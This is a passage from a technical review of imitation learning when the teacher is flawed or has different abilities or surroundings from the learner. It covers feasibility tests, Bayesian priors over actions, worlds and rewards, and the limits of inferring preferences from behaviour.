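Three experiments compare learners with and without the test. In the first, on an open grid, the teacher had compass moves and the learners had skewed ones (north, south, north-east and south-west). The shortest route takes 18 compass moves but 27 skewed ones, so no learner could match the teacher's rate of reaching the goal. Five per cent of moves changed at random, and the results are averages over ten runs. The learner with the test did best, and only the random changes kept the learner without it from getting stuck permanently.

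In the second experiment, the teacher and learners had the same compass moves, but the learners' world contained obstacles that the teacher's did not. A learner that moved towards an obstacle stayed where it was. The results followed the same pattern as in the first experiment, and the learner without the test kept returning to cells where an obstacle blocked the way to the goal. The test therefore handles differences in surroundings as well as differences in ability, since both show up as moves that the teacher makes and the learner can't.

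The third experiment blocked all but two of the cells on the teacher's path. The learner with the test built a route parallel to the path and still did slightly better than a learner with no teacher. The learner without the test got stuck at a doorway and did far worse than both. The learner with the test benefited from a prior that let it wrongly believe it could step from neighbouring cells onto the blocked path. Because of this belief, some of the path's high value spread to those cells and marked out a route it could follow.

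### Keeping useful guidance

When the learner rejects a move it cannot make, it may also lose everything the teacher showed beyond that move. Suppose the teacher moves from *s* to *t* and then on to a reward, so the learner gives *s* a high value. If the learner later finds the move infeasible, the value of *s* depends only on the learner's own knowledge of the area. If it has already learned another way to get from *s* to the teacher's path, the value drops slightly and the learner keeps exploring in that direction. Price and Boutilier call such a detour a "bridge".

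Without a bridge, the value of *s* can fall sharply. The learner's estimates for little-used actions are still close to the prior, which gives each neighbouring state a small probability, so very little of the reward's value reaches *s*. The states leading to *s* then lose value too, and the learner stops exploring there. This is more likely in hard problems, because the learner may collect enough evidence to reject the move long before it finds a way around it.

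Price and Boutilier's solution is *k*-step repair. When the learner finds a teacher's move infeasible, it first checks its own transition model for a route of at most *k* steps from *s* to a later point on the teacher's path. If there is one, the learner can safely drop the teacher's move. If not, it keeps the teacher's high value for now and explores with a random walk of *k*² steps, which takes it about *k* steps away on average. It repeats this up to *n* times. If it still has no route, it marks the state as irreparable and stops using the teacher's guidance there.

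Beliefs about connectivity help a designer choose these numbers. Price and Boutilier suggest that *n* should be greater than 8*k* − 4 on a grid with eight-way connections and little noise. In the experiment with skewed moves, they used *k* = 3 and *n* = 20, which puts *n* exactly at that limit. The designer also needs some idea of how long a typical detour will be. If *n* is very large, the learner can perform worse than one with no teacher, because the learner keeps looking for a bridge that may not exist.

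The test of repair used a grid with a river three cells wide. Each step in the river carried a penalty of 0.2 and the goal on the far side was worth 1, so a direct crossing carried a penalty of 0.6 and still left a positive total reward before discounting. The teacher used compass moves to walk along the bank and then cross. The learners had skewed moves, so they could not copy the teacher's step east into the river.

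Both learners with a teacher lost reward early on because the teacher's example drew them into the water. The learner without repair then found that it could not make the teacher's move and avoided the river from then on, which also kept it away from the goal. After 1,000 steps, the high values spreading back from the goal stopped abruptly at that move. The learner with repair (*k* = 3) kept exploring near the teacher's path and losing reward until it found a bridge. It then quickly settled on the best route. A learner with no teacher found the goal in only one of ten runs.

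The river example shows that protection from a teacher can be excessive. The feasibility test was correct about a single step, but the learner treated the result as a reason to abandon the whole route. Repair relies on the more general belief that a learner unable to copy one step can probably get around it. This was true in the river example, but on a grid with no way across, the learner would have made up to 20 useless searches at that point.

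### Degrees of feasibility

Price and Boutilier's test gives a yes-or-no answer for each state, though they mention that a smoother measure is possible. Later researchers needed one because robots move through continuous positions, where an exact match between two bodies is rare. According to the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025), Cao and Sadigh's method trains an inverse dynamics model, which takes two successive states and outputs the action that connects them, or "None" if no action does. The survey notes that such a model can be hard to learn accurately.

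Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, object that a yes-or-no answer also discards demonstrations that the learner can almost follow. In their example, a robot arm with three movable joints learns to shelve a book from demonstrations by an arm with seven. The simpler arm can follow demonstrations that go over the books already on the shelf, but not those that go around them, and it might hit the books if it tried to follow those as closely as possible.

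Their method first trains the learner to track each demonstration as well as its own body allows. It then scores the whole demonstration by how far the learner strayed:

feasibility = exp[(−Σ γ_f^t × distance at step t − C) ÷ σ]

The discount γ_f reduces the weight of later steps, because one early error can disrupt every step after it. The setting σ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. The learner then samples higher-scoring demonstrations more often. In four simulated environments and on a real robot arm, this produced better policies than earlier methods.

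The constant C is usually the best total that any demonstration achieves, which makes the top score 1. The scores therefore only compare the demonstrations with one another and cannot show when the learner is unable to reproduce any of them. If the seven-joint arm had gone around the books every time, the least awkward of those demonstrations would still have received full weight. Cao and colleagues assume that the useful demonstrations are enough to learn the best policy, which rules this case out.

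Differences between bodies also limit how a learner can practise. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) reports experiments in which the learner's simulated body had different limb lengths and joint ranges from the expert's. Behavioural cloning performed poorly in all of them. One way to speed up learning is to restart the learner in states the expert visited, but a differently shaped body cannot be put into those states. Restarting it in states from a policy it could carry out did speed up learning.

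Another option is to change the teaching. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, had 15 people demonstrate two tasks with a hand-held gripper, which records motion but not robot commands. A model trained on the robot's own movements predicted how closely the robot could reproduce each demonstrated motion. The demonstrators saw this prediction on a screen after each attempt, felt the handle vibrate during the attempt, or both. The robot also learned without the parts of the data that it was predicted to reproduce poorly.

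With both kinds of feedback, the robot succeeded in 90 per cent of the peg-insertion trials and 88 per cent of the circle-tracing trials. Without feedback or filtering, it succeeded in none of the peg trials and 27 per cent of the circle trials. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, since every participant first gave the demonstrations without feedback.

A further comparison separates the effect of better demonstrations from that of filtering. When the robot learned from all the demonstrations made with both kinds of feedback, filtering made almost no difference. The success rate was 90 per cent against 88 for the peg, and 88 per cent in both cases for the circle. When the robot learned from only the first half, filtering raised success from 32 to 76 per cent for the peg and from 36 to 64 per cent for the circle. The first half contained less data, but it also came from people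 still learning what the robot could do. The results suggest that filtering matters most when the teacher has not yet adapted to the learner.

The robot may need to operate for a long time to train an accurate model of its own movements. Takahashi and colleagues propose shortening this time by building in prior knowledge of the robot's mechanics, such as its joint limits. This would serve much the same purpose as a connectivity prior on a grid.

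### Trusting the teacher first or last

All these methods need a starting assumption about moves that the learner has not yet tested. Price and Boutilier assume that the learner can make them. In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the robot gives a demonstrated movement little weight until it has made similar movements itself.

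The method builds on adversarial imitation, in which one network learns to distinguish the robot's movements from the demonstrations, and the robot is rewarded for movements that the network classifies as demonstrations. A second network learns to reconstruct the robot's own past movements. Because it reconstructs unfamiliar movements poorly, its error on a demonstrated movement indicates how different that movement is from the robot's past movements. Each demonstrated movement influences the first network according to a weight, which ranges from near 1 when the error is low to near 0 when it is high.

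The table compares this method with one that estimates the quality of demonstrations instead of their feasibility, and one that uses no weights. In the first two rows, a simulated point had to reach a goal without exceeding its speed limits. In the other two, a four-legged robot learned from human demonstrations to walk to an object and pick it up.

| Task | Feasibility weights | Quality weights | No weights |
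|---|---|---|---|
| Point, one path at two speeds | 90% | 20% | 15% |
| Point, five paths | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| Simulated robot, random target | 86% | 26% | 35% |
| Real robot, random target | 80% | 30% | 20% |

The figures for the real robot come from only ten trials per method, but the advantage is large in every row. The quality weights did worse than no weights on the task with five paths, only two of which the point could follow. The only flaw in any of the demonstrations there was that the learner could not carry it out.

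The weights also changed as intended during training. On the task with two speeds, the average weight of the feasible demonstrations rose from 0.14 after 100 rounds to 0.92 after 3,000, while that of the infeasible ones rose from 0.02 to 0.14. Part of this rise occurs because the method gradually relaxes its thresholds, so the widening gap between the two groups is better evidence that experience helped the robot tell them apart.

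A learner that trusts the teacher first wastes time on impossible moves, but it learns from its failures which moves those are. A learner that distrusts the teacher first avoids these failures, which helps a robot that could fall over. However, it may also give little weight to a move that it could make but has never tried, which gives it less reason to try the move. It then depends on ordinary exploration to come across something similar. The success rates in the table suggest that exploration was enough for these tasks, but Takebayashi and colleagues did not compare their method with one that trusts the teacher first and then tests the teacher's moves.

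Their method also judges a movement mainly by whether the robot's body can make it. They acknowledge that terrain, obstacles and object positions can matter too, and plan to include camera and depth data. Without that data, a robot that has often walked forward would give a high weight to a demonstration of walking forward, even if a wall now blocked its path. Price and Boutilier's learner could detect such a wall because it kept separate counts for every cell, but it needed enough evidence from each one.

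## Combining demonstrations with prior beliefs about the task

The islands trapped Price and Boutilier's learner because it kept its counts of the teacher's moves separate from the counts for its own actions. A Bayesian learner can connect them by treating the teacher's behaviour and its own experience as evidence about the same unknowns. Its lessons from a bad teacher then depend on whether its prior is about the effects of its actions, the teacher's policy, or the world and the policy together.

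To compare these choices, suppose a robot reaches a fork between a bridge and a footpath along a river. Both lead to its charger, but the bridge is shorter, so it has a value of 0.8 and the footpath 0.5. Out of habit, the teacher takes the footpath in all five demonstrations. Ideally, the robot would learn from them how to reach the footpath but still take the bridge.

### Working out which action the teacher took

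*A Bayesian Approach to Imitation in Reinforcement Learning* (Price and Boutilier, 2003) describes a learner that combines its prior knowledge, its own experience and what it infers from watching expert teachers. The learner sees changes in the teacher's state but not the actions that caused them. It therefore estimates how likely each of its own actions is to be the one the teacher took, and uses that probability to weight each observed change as evidence about the action.

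Suppose the robot has two controls, *a* and *b*, and is unsure what either does. For *a*, its prior counts plus its own tries come to 3 for the footpath and 1 for the bridge. For *b*, they come to 1 and 3. The robot assumes that the teacher uses the same control every time at this fork, and at first considers each control equally likely to be the one the teacher uses.

If the teacher uses *a*, the first move leads to the footpath with probability 3/4. Adding that move to the count makes the probability of the second 4/5, and so on:

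Pr(five moves to the footpath, if *a*) = 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 = 3/8

Pr(five moves to the footpath, if *b*) = 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 = 1/56

The teacher's moves are 21 times as likely under *a* as under *b*, so the probability that the teacher used *a* is 21/22, or 0.95. A robot that took its estimates of 3/4 and 1/4 as exact would be more than 99 per cent sure. A robot that uses the counts is more cautious because it allows for *b* leading to the footpath more often than the few tries of *b* suggest.

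The robot can now update its beliefs about both controls. For each one, it averages two estimates, one that includes the teacher's five moves and one that leaves them out:

Pr(footpath, if *a*) = 21/22 × 8/9 + 1/22 × 3/4 ≈ 0.88

Pr(footpath, if *b*) = 1/22 × 6/9 + 21/22 × 1/4 ≈ 0.27

The update uses the teacher's poor choice to improve the robot's model of the fork, not as a recommendation. If we ignore the discount for a single step, the value of *a* falls from 0.575 to 0.535, because the robot is now surer that *a* leads to the worse route. The value of *b* hardly changes, from 0.725 to 0.719. The robot therefore presses *b* and heads for the bridge, whereas a behavioural clone would press *a*.

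This design also avoids the problem with the islands. In a cell that the teacher never enters, the learner has no teacher moves to assign to any action, so it relies on its prior and its own attempts. It has no separate guess about the teacher that could persist after those attempts fail.

The robot can also revise its belief that the teacher was using *a*. If it tries *a* ten times and reaches the bridge every time, the probability it gives that belief drops from 95 to 12 per cent. Most of the teacher's five moves then count as evidence about *b* instead.

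However, the result depends on how likely the robot thought the teacher was to use each control before it watched. Too much faith in the teacher's competence can damage the robot's beliefs about its own controls. Suppose the robot trusts the teacher to choose well, and so starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the teacher uses *b*, the better control. After the five moves, it still gives *b* a probability of 82 per cent. Because it thinks *b* probably led the teacher to the footpath, it lowers its estimate of how often *b* reaches the bridge from 75 to 41 per cent. Its estimate of *b*'s value falls to 0.62, so it would now prefer a third control worth 0.65, even though *b* is better.

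A teacher whose abilities differ from the robot's causes a similar error. Suppose each of the robot's two controls has counts of 1 for the footpath and 3 for the bridge, and the teacher reaches the footpath with a control that the robot lacks. The robot has to attribute the result to one of its own controls, so its estimate of how often each leads to the footpath rises from 25 to 46 per cent.

A designer could prevent most of this by adding the hypothesis that the teacher used none of the robot's controls. If this hypothesis has a count of 1 for each route and all three hypotheses start out equally likely, its probability rises to 82 per cent after the five moves. The robot's estimates for its own controls then rise only to 29 per cent. The extra hypothesis has much the same effect as Price and Boutilier's feasibility test, but it acts gradually, whereas the test makes a yes-or-no decision.

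A connectivity prior can make attribution much faster. If the count for reaching the footpath with *b* is zero, a single move by the teacher is enough for the robot to conclude that the teacher used *a*. But if that zero is wrong and the teacher used *b*, the robot still attributes the move to *a* with complete certainty, and each further observation of the teacher strengthens its false belief about *a*.

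Price tested the Bayesian version of implicit imitation in several experiments and concluded that it smoothly combines the teacher's information with prior knowledge and optimal exploration.

More recent methods often use an inverse dynamics model to infer actions from the teacher's changes of state. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025) builds on one such method, BCO. The robot first moves under an arbitrary policy, trains the model on its own recorded states and actions, and then applies it to the teacher's states.

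BCO uses the predicted actions to learn a policy, so at the fork it would correctly identify *a* and then copy it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the same predictions can instead help train a model of what actions do. That use is closer to Price and Boutilier's. The paper also warns that several actions may produce similar outcomes, in which case a single best guess about the action hides uncertainty.

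*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) considers a learner that has no records of any actions, only of what several teachers saw from one moment to the next. Each teacher may prefer different actions, but an action has the same effects whoever takes it:

Pr(next observation, for this teacher) = Σ over actions of Pr(this teacher takes the action) × Pr(next observation, given the action)

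Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *a* leads to the footpath 90 per cent of the time and *b* 20 per cent. A teacher who chooses *a* on 80 per cent of visits reaches the footpath 76 per cent of the time. On its own, this figure could come from one unreliable action. A better teacher who chooses *a* on only 30 per cent of visits reaches the footpath 41 per cent of the time, and the difference shows there must be at least two actions. A careless teacher can therefore be useful because they behave differently from a skilled one.

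The method assumes that the learner knows how many actions there are, and it can recover the actions but not their labels. The robot could learn that one action usually leads to the footpath, but not which of its buttons performs that action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes linking such inferred actions to real commands as an additional challenge. The method also assumes that teachers differ only in their choices, which would be false if one of them had better wheels.

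### A rough reward function as a prior on the teacher

Syed and Schapire (2012; first published in 2007), in *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior*, use prior knowledge to predict the teacher's behaviour. They give the learner a rough model of the task, including rewards, which they call the modelling MDP. The learner assumes that the teacher is more likely to follow a policy if that policy has a high value in this model:

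prior weight of policy π = exp(α · V(π))

The setting α controls how strongly the prior favours high-value policies. If α is 20, a policy worth 0.8 has about 400 times the prior weight of one worth 0.5.

Syed and Schapire developed the method for automated telephone agents, which must decide what to ask a caller and when to pass the call to a person. Callers rarely indicate how satisfied they are, so designers base the rewards largely on intuition. But callers and operators both want to finish quickly, and designers can encode this in a modelling MDP by giving higher rewards to states near the end of a call. Because hand-written rewards are often wrong, Syed and Schapire use them only to form the prior and define the teacher's policy as the best one.

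The learner looks for the policy that maximises this total:

L(π) = Σ K(s, a, t) · log π(s, a, t) + α · V(π), summing over states, actions and time steps

Here *K* is the number of times the teacher took action *a* in state *s* at time *t*, and π(s, a, t) is the policy's probability of doing so. When α is zero, the resulting policy matches how often the teacher chose each action.

At the fork, the prior protects the robot for only a few demonstrations. Suppose the modelling MDP contains the correct values of 0.8 and 0.5, each control reliably leads to one route, and α is 20. If the teacher has taken the footpath *n* times and the bridge never, the policy that maximises L takes the footpath with probability *n*/6, up to 1. With no demonstrations, the robot always takes the bridge. It takes the footpath half the time after three demonstrations, 83 per cent of the time after five, and every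 time after six.

A larger α would delay this but not prevent it, because the learner aims to reproduce the teacher's policy. The prior can therefore correct a mistake the teacher makes occasionally, but not one the learner observes often enough. In Price and Boutilier's design, by contrast, more observations of the footpath make the robot more certain of how to avoid it.

#### The algorithm and its guarantee

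Finding the best policy is difficult because the value of an action depends on what the policy does later. Syed and Schapire allow the policy to differ at each time step. Their algorithm improves the policy at each step in turn, holding the other steps fixed, and repeats the cycle until L stops rising noticeably.

Fixing the other steps makes each problem simple enough to solve separately in each state. For actions that the teacher took, the new probabilities have this form:

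π(s, a) = K(s, a) ÷ [λ − B(s, a)]

*B* is larger when the policy is likely to reach the state and the action leads somewhere valuable. The algorithm finds λ, the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it. If an action that the teacher never took has a high enough *B*, it receives the probability left over, which is how the robot can choose the bridge after seeing only the footpath. In practice, the algorithm needed only a handful of iterations.

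Syed and Schapire prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point of L, where small changes to the policy bring no first-order improvement. The policy at that point may not be the best overall, and because the algorithm starts from a random policy, different runs could end in different places. Their proof sketch assumes that each solution lies in the interior of the set of policies, so every action keeps some probability, but the formula often gives no probability to actions the teacher never took. The guarantee concerns how well the policy fits the demonstrations and the prior, not how much reward it earns.

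#### An imperfect map and a good teacher

Syed and Schapire tested the method on random mazes of 30 by 30 cells, with the start and goal in opposite corners. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of landing the traveller in a random adjacent cell. Obstacles filled 15 per cent of the cells and carried an average penalty of two-thirds of the goal's reward. Each action also had a duplicate with the same effects, so many different policies had equally high values.

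In the main experiment, the teacher followed an optimal policy, but the learner's modelling MDP left out the obstacles. The prior therefore favoured heading straight for the goal, and the teacher's detours around obstacles looked like mistakes. Averaged over 50 mazes, the prior still made the learner's estimate of the teacher's policy more accurate at every value of α tested, over a range of three orders of magnitude.

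Syed and Schapire compared the value-based prior with a Dirichlet prior on the teacher's actions, which they attribute to Price and Boutilier (2003). The Dirichlet prior gives imaginary counts to the actions that are optimal in the modelling MDP. For some values of α, it was more accurate than the value-based prior with few demonstrations, but it became less accurate as their number grew. Syed and Schapire explain that a Dirichlet prior has to favour one policy, which skews the estimate if the teacher follows another of equally high value, whereas the value-based prior gives both the same weight.

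A Dirichlet prior on actions can also be very weak. *Online Adaptation for Enhancing Imitation Learning Policies* (2024) sets the initial count for each action to the probability that an imitation policy gives it, so the counts add up to 1. The learner then adds the actions it retrieves from an expert to these counts. If the original policy chose the bridge 90 per cent of the time, five footpath choices by the expert would leave counts of 0.9 for the bridge and 5.1 for the footpath, giving the footpath a probability of 85 per cent. This weak prior is suitable when the expert is better than the original policy, but it gives the learner almost no protection from a worse one.

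#### When the learner doesn't know the transitions

These results assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities in the modelling MDP. Syed and Schapire also describe a version that estimates these probabilities along with the policy. It treats each random outcome as another choice, and the prior then favours combinations of policies and transitions that have a high value.

This version is risky because it builds wishful thinking into the prior. A robot with little experience of a control would lean towards believing that the control leads to the bridge, simply because the bridge is valuable. In Syed and Schapire's mazes, this version was at first less accurate than using no prior, and became more accurate only with more demonstrations. They suspect that poor early estimates of the transitions distorted the values. This is some of the more direct evidence that a prior about good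 behaviour depends on accurate beliefs about which moves are possible.

#### Worse teachers

Finally, Syed and Schapire varied the quality of the teacher. They took optimal policies for five mazes, replaced the best action with a random one in some states, and added small random changes to the probabilities. This gave them groups of 50 teachers whose policies averaged about 90, 81 and 73 per cent of the optimal value. The method became less accurate as the teachers got worse, but Syed and Schapire report that the prior still helped when the teachers were at around 80 per cent of the optimal value.

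This experiment shows that a rough reward function can help to predict a flawed teacher, but it does not test whether the prior protects learners from the teacher's mistakes. Syed and Schapire measured error by the distance from the teacher's policy, so a learner with no error would have copied the teacher's mistakes exactly and earned 80 per cent of the optimal value. If the prior corrected some of those mistakes, the learner would have earned more reward but scored worse on this measure. To test protection, Syed and Schapire would have had to report the rewards that the learned policies earned.

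### Beliefs about the world and the expert together

If an expert knows the world well, the expert's choices also reveal something about it. A guide who always avoids a bridge may know that it is blocked. Doshi-Velez, Wingate and colleagues (2010), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Priors for Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea for tasks in which the learner receives only partial observations of its state. The learner considers many possible worlds and weighs each one roughly as follows:

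weight of a world = its prior probability × how well it fits the observations and rewards × how well good policies for it explain the expert's actions

Doshi-Velez and colleagues use a prior that favours worlds with few important states and policies with few internal steps. The prior is "nonparametric", which here means that the designer does not fix the number of states in advance. It allows infinitely many states, but a few of them are likely to account for most visits. The prior over policies comes from the same mathematics with the roles of actions and observations swapped, because a policy takes in observations and produces actions, whereas a model of a world does the reverse.

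They describe three algorithms, which differ in how they connect the expert's policy to the world:

- Algorithm 1 assumes that the expert followed the best plan for the true world. It samples worlds that fit the observations, computes the best plan for each, and gives more weight to worlds whose plans match the expert's actions.
- Algorithm 2 allows the expert to be imperfect. It samples worlds and policies separately and weighs each pair by exp(V), where V is the policy's value in that world. This is the form of Syed and Schapire's prior with α set to 1.
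- Algorithm 3 alternates between the two, sampling a policy that suits the current world and the expert's actions, and then a world that suits the policy. This avoids wasting samples on pairs that fit badly.

#### Is the bridge blocked?

The fork example shows the effect of these assumptions when the expert is wrong. Suppose the robot has never tried the bridge and believes it is equally likely to be open or blocked. Crossing is worth 0.8 if the bridge is open and nothing if it is blocked, while the footpath is worth 0.5 either way. The bridge is open, but the expert takes the footpath out of habit.

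For algorithm 3, Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a smoothed weight, exp[a · (V − best V)²], which compares the expert's policy with the best one for that world. The parameter *a* must be negative, or the weight would favour bad policies. The table uses *a* = −10 and assumes that all the sampled policies take the footpath.

| Algorithm | Weight if open | Weight if blocked | Probability that the bridge is blocked |
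|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | exp(0.5) | exp(0.5) | 50% |
| 3 | exp(−0.9) | 1 | 71% |

Under algorithm 1, the robot wrongly becomes certain that the bridge is closed, because an expert with a perfect plan would have crossed an open bridge. Under algorithm 2, it learns nothing about the bridge, because the footpath is equally good whether or not the bridge is open. Algorithm 3 falls between the two and approaches the certainty of algorithm 1 as *a* becomes more negative.

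These beliefs affect whether the robot ever discovers its mistake. Doshi-Velez and colleagues' model-based versions use a form of posterior sampling, so the learner draws one possible world from its beliefs and acts as if that world were real. The robot would try the bridge about half the time with algorithm 2 and soon find it open, but it would never try the bridge with algorithm 1.

But if the expert had been right that the bridge was blocked, algorithm 1 would have saved the robot a wasted trip and algorithm 2 would not. Inferring more from an expert's choices increases both the benefit of good choices and the harm of bad ones. Price and Boutilier's learner would keep its initial belief about the bridge, because it draws no conclusions from the teacher's reasons.

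#### Results with good and imperfect experts

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compared the algorithms on ten standard problems with up to 16,321 states. In each of ten trials per method, the learner interacted with the world 2,500 times and sometimes received an expert's demonstration, though none in the last quarter of the trial. One baseline used the same prior over worlds but no expert data. The table shows the total reward on five of the problems.

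| Problem | States | No expert data | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Algorithm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | −2,200 | −1,400 | −530 | −220 |
| Shuttle | 8 | −53 | 79 | 150 | 51 |
| Gridworld | 26 | −2,000 | −620 | −700 | 460 |
| Beach | 100 | 190 | 140 | 180 | 190 |
| Tag | 870 | −16,000 | −6,900 | −7,400 | −3,500 |

Algorithm 3 had the highest total on eight of the ten problems, all but shuttle and beach. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that expert data never reduces performance with their approach, but the results on the beach problem, in which the learner tracks a ball on a grid, don't support this. Algorithm 1 earned less there than a baseline without expert data, both in total and at the end of training, though the difference (140 against 190) could be chance. Another baseline, which knew the correct number of states but had no expert data, earned 350, the most of any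 method.

A separate test shows that the prior can help without any expert. The learner had to cross a grid of 26 states whose squares had irrelevant colours. The best policy was to go east until reaching a wall and then south. The baseline treated the colours as signs of many different states and could not learn any of them well. Algorithm 2 learned faster because its prior favoured worlds that a simple policy could handle.

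Only one experiment used an expert that was clearly imperfect. A simulated snake with ten body segments earned rewards for wriggling along a twisting course, and the demonstrations came from a controller that was reasonable but not optimal. Learners given these demonstrations still beat the baseline. The method formally requires an optimal expert, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite this result as a sign that the requirement can be relaxed in practice. But the controller already knew how to complete the course, so the test resembles learning from an inefficient teacher more than from a misleading one. The researchers did not test experts of different quality on the same task.

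An expert can also mislead a learner by acting on information the learner can't observe. A guide who knows that a bridge is open crosses without checking, and a robot that copies the guide will also cross on days when the bridge is blocked. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by adding a prior on the penalty for exploration that the expert never demonstrated. If the prior puts only a small penalty on checking the bridge, the robot can decide to check first, even though no demonstration includes that step.

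## Inferring a teacher's goal with a right or wrong map

Price and Boutilier's learner knew its own rewards, so a bad teacher could mislead it about which moves were possible but not about what to aim for. A learner that must infer its rewards from the teacher's behaviour uses its transition model, or map, both to work out what the teacher wanted and to plan how to get it. If the map is wrong, the learner can therefore infer the wrong goal, and it may keep that goal even after correcting the map.

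### A prior over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat every possible reward function as a hypothesis. The learner starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it each time it sees the teacher take an action. It assumes that the teacher is trying to maximise reward, follows a policy that doesn't change over time, and is more likely to choose actions of higher value:

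Pr(action a in state s, if the rewards are R) = exp(β · Q(s, a, R)) ÷ Σ over actions b of exp(β · Q(s, b, R))

Q(s, a, R) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. The rationality parameter β, which Ramachandran and Amir call α, sets how strongly the teacher prefers better actions. The teacher chooses at random when β is zero and almost always takes the best action when β is very high. To update its beliefs, the learner multiplies the prior probability of each R by the probabilities of all the observed actions under that R, then rescales the results so that they total 1.

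The learner uses its transition model to compute Q from the Bellman equation for each candidate reward function. Changing the map therefore changes the values the learner assigns to the teacher's options, and so which rewards best explain the same behaviour.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different tasks. If most states probably have rewards close to zero, the prior can be a bell curve centred on zero or a distribution with a sharper peak there. If a task has a few goals and many worthless states, the prior can make very high and very low rewards more likely than middling ones. For adventure games, they use a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring situations, since whether a door is locked doesn't matter once the player has the treasure.

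The learner also needs a way to act while it is unsure of the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir prove that it minimises its expected loss by averaging the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and following the best policy for that average. Finding this average takes a lot of computation because the learner has to solve the task again for each candidate reward function. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves from one reward function to a similar one, so it can usually adjust the previous solution instead of starting again.

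They tested the method on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect teacher. One had not finished learning its task, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered both rewards and policies more accurately than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell. But it takes the transition model as given, so these results don't show how well it works when that model is wrong.

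### Why did the teacher take the long way?

In this invented example, a robot watches a teacher choose between two paths. The short path has a penalty of 2 and the long path has a penalty of 6. The robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to the short path having an additional hidden penalty of 10, perhaps because it crosses a flower bed that the owner wants to protect. The teacher takes the long path.

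If the short way was open to the teacher and β is 1, the robot compares these probabilities:

Pr(long way, if there is a penalty) = exp(−6) ÷ [exp(−6) + exp(−12)] ≈ 0.998

Pr(long way, if there is no penalty) = exp(−6) ÷ [exp(−6) + exp(−2)] ≈ 0.018

Pr(penalty, after seeing the long way) = 0.2 × 0.998 ÷ (0.2 × 0.998 + 0.8 × 0.018) ≈ 0.93

If the robot knows that a barrier blocked the short way for the teacher, it learns nothing about the penalty from the teacher's choice, because the teacher would have taken the long way whatever the penalty was. The table shows both cases and two intermediate ones. The third column gives the robot's expected cost of taking the short way after one demonstration, assuming it knows the way is open now. The last column assumes that the teacher took the long way five times and that any barrier was there every time.

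| Robot's assumption | Probability of penalty | Expected cost of short way | Probability after five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way open, β = 1 | 0.93 | 11.3 | Over 0.99 |
| Way blocked for the teacher | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| Even odds of a block, β = 1 | 0.33 | 5.3 | 0.33 |
| Way open, β = 0.1 | 0.29 | 4.9 | 0.73 |

The robot should take the short way if its expected cost is below 6, that is, if the probability of the penalty is below 0.4. After one demonstration, only the robot in the first row avoids the short way.

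If there was a barrier and no penalty, the robot in the first row has made a map error. The teacher chose well, but the robot is wrong about the options the teacher had, so it infers a penalty that doesn't exist and will incur a loss of 6 instead of 2 on every later trip. The opposite map error makes the robot miss a real penalty. If the way was open and the teacher was avoiding the flower bed, a robot that believes there was a barrier leaves the probability of a penalty at 0.2, takes the short way expecting a loss of 4, and incurs a loss of 12.

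If the way was open and there was no penalty, the teacher made the error, perhaps out of habit. A low β protects the robot from copying the error at first, but the formula treats each repetition of the habit as an independent choice. With β at 0.1, the probability of the penalty passes 0.4 after the third demonstration, and the robot starts to copy the habit. A low β also makes the robot slow to learn from a teacher who is avoiding a real penalty.

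When the robot is instead uncertain about the map, further demonstrations at the same fork leave the probability at 0.33, because a single barrier explains all five detours as well as it explains one. A single detour raises the robot's probability that there was a barrier from 50 to 82 per cent. To learn more about the penalty, the robot would have to check whether there was a barrier or see the teacher choose a route when the short way was clearly open. Testing whether the robot can take the short way would not show whether the teacher could.

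*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error, in which the learner is wrong about the options available to the teacher. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), that paper shows that such errors can be catastrophic.

The fork also shows a problem with a shortcut in the original method. When Ramachandran and Amir sample reward functions, they treat the sum in the likelihood's denominator as a constant, although it depends on the rewards. The robot needs that sum to compare the way the teacher chose with the way the teacher turned down. The long way has a total reward of −6 whether or not the short way has a penalty, so without the sum the robot would learn nothing from the teacher's choice, even if it knew that the short way was open.

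### When behaviour fits every goal

The robot at the fork could consider more explanations by putting a prior on the teacher's kind of irrationality as well as on the penalty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the result:

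policy = p(R)

For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. For example, a planner could ignore the rewards and always produce the observed policy. Every reward function therefore remains possible, however much the learner observes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so even a perfect map does not solve the problem.

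The usual remedy would be to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. They show that three absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless of rewards.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and the planner picks whatever is most rewarding immediately.
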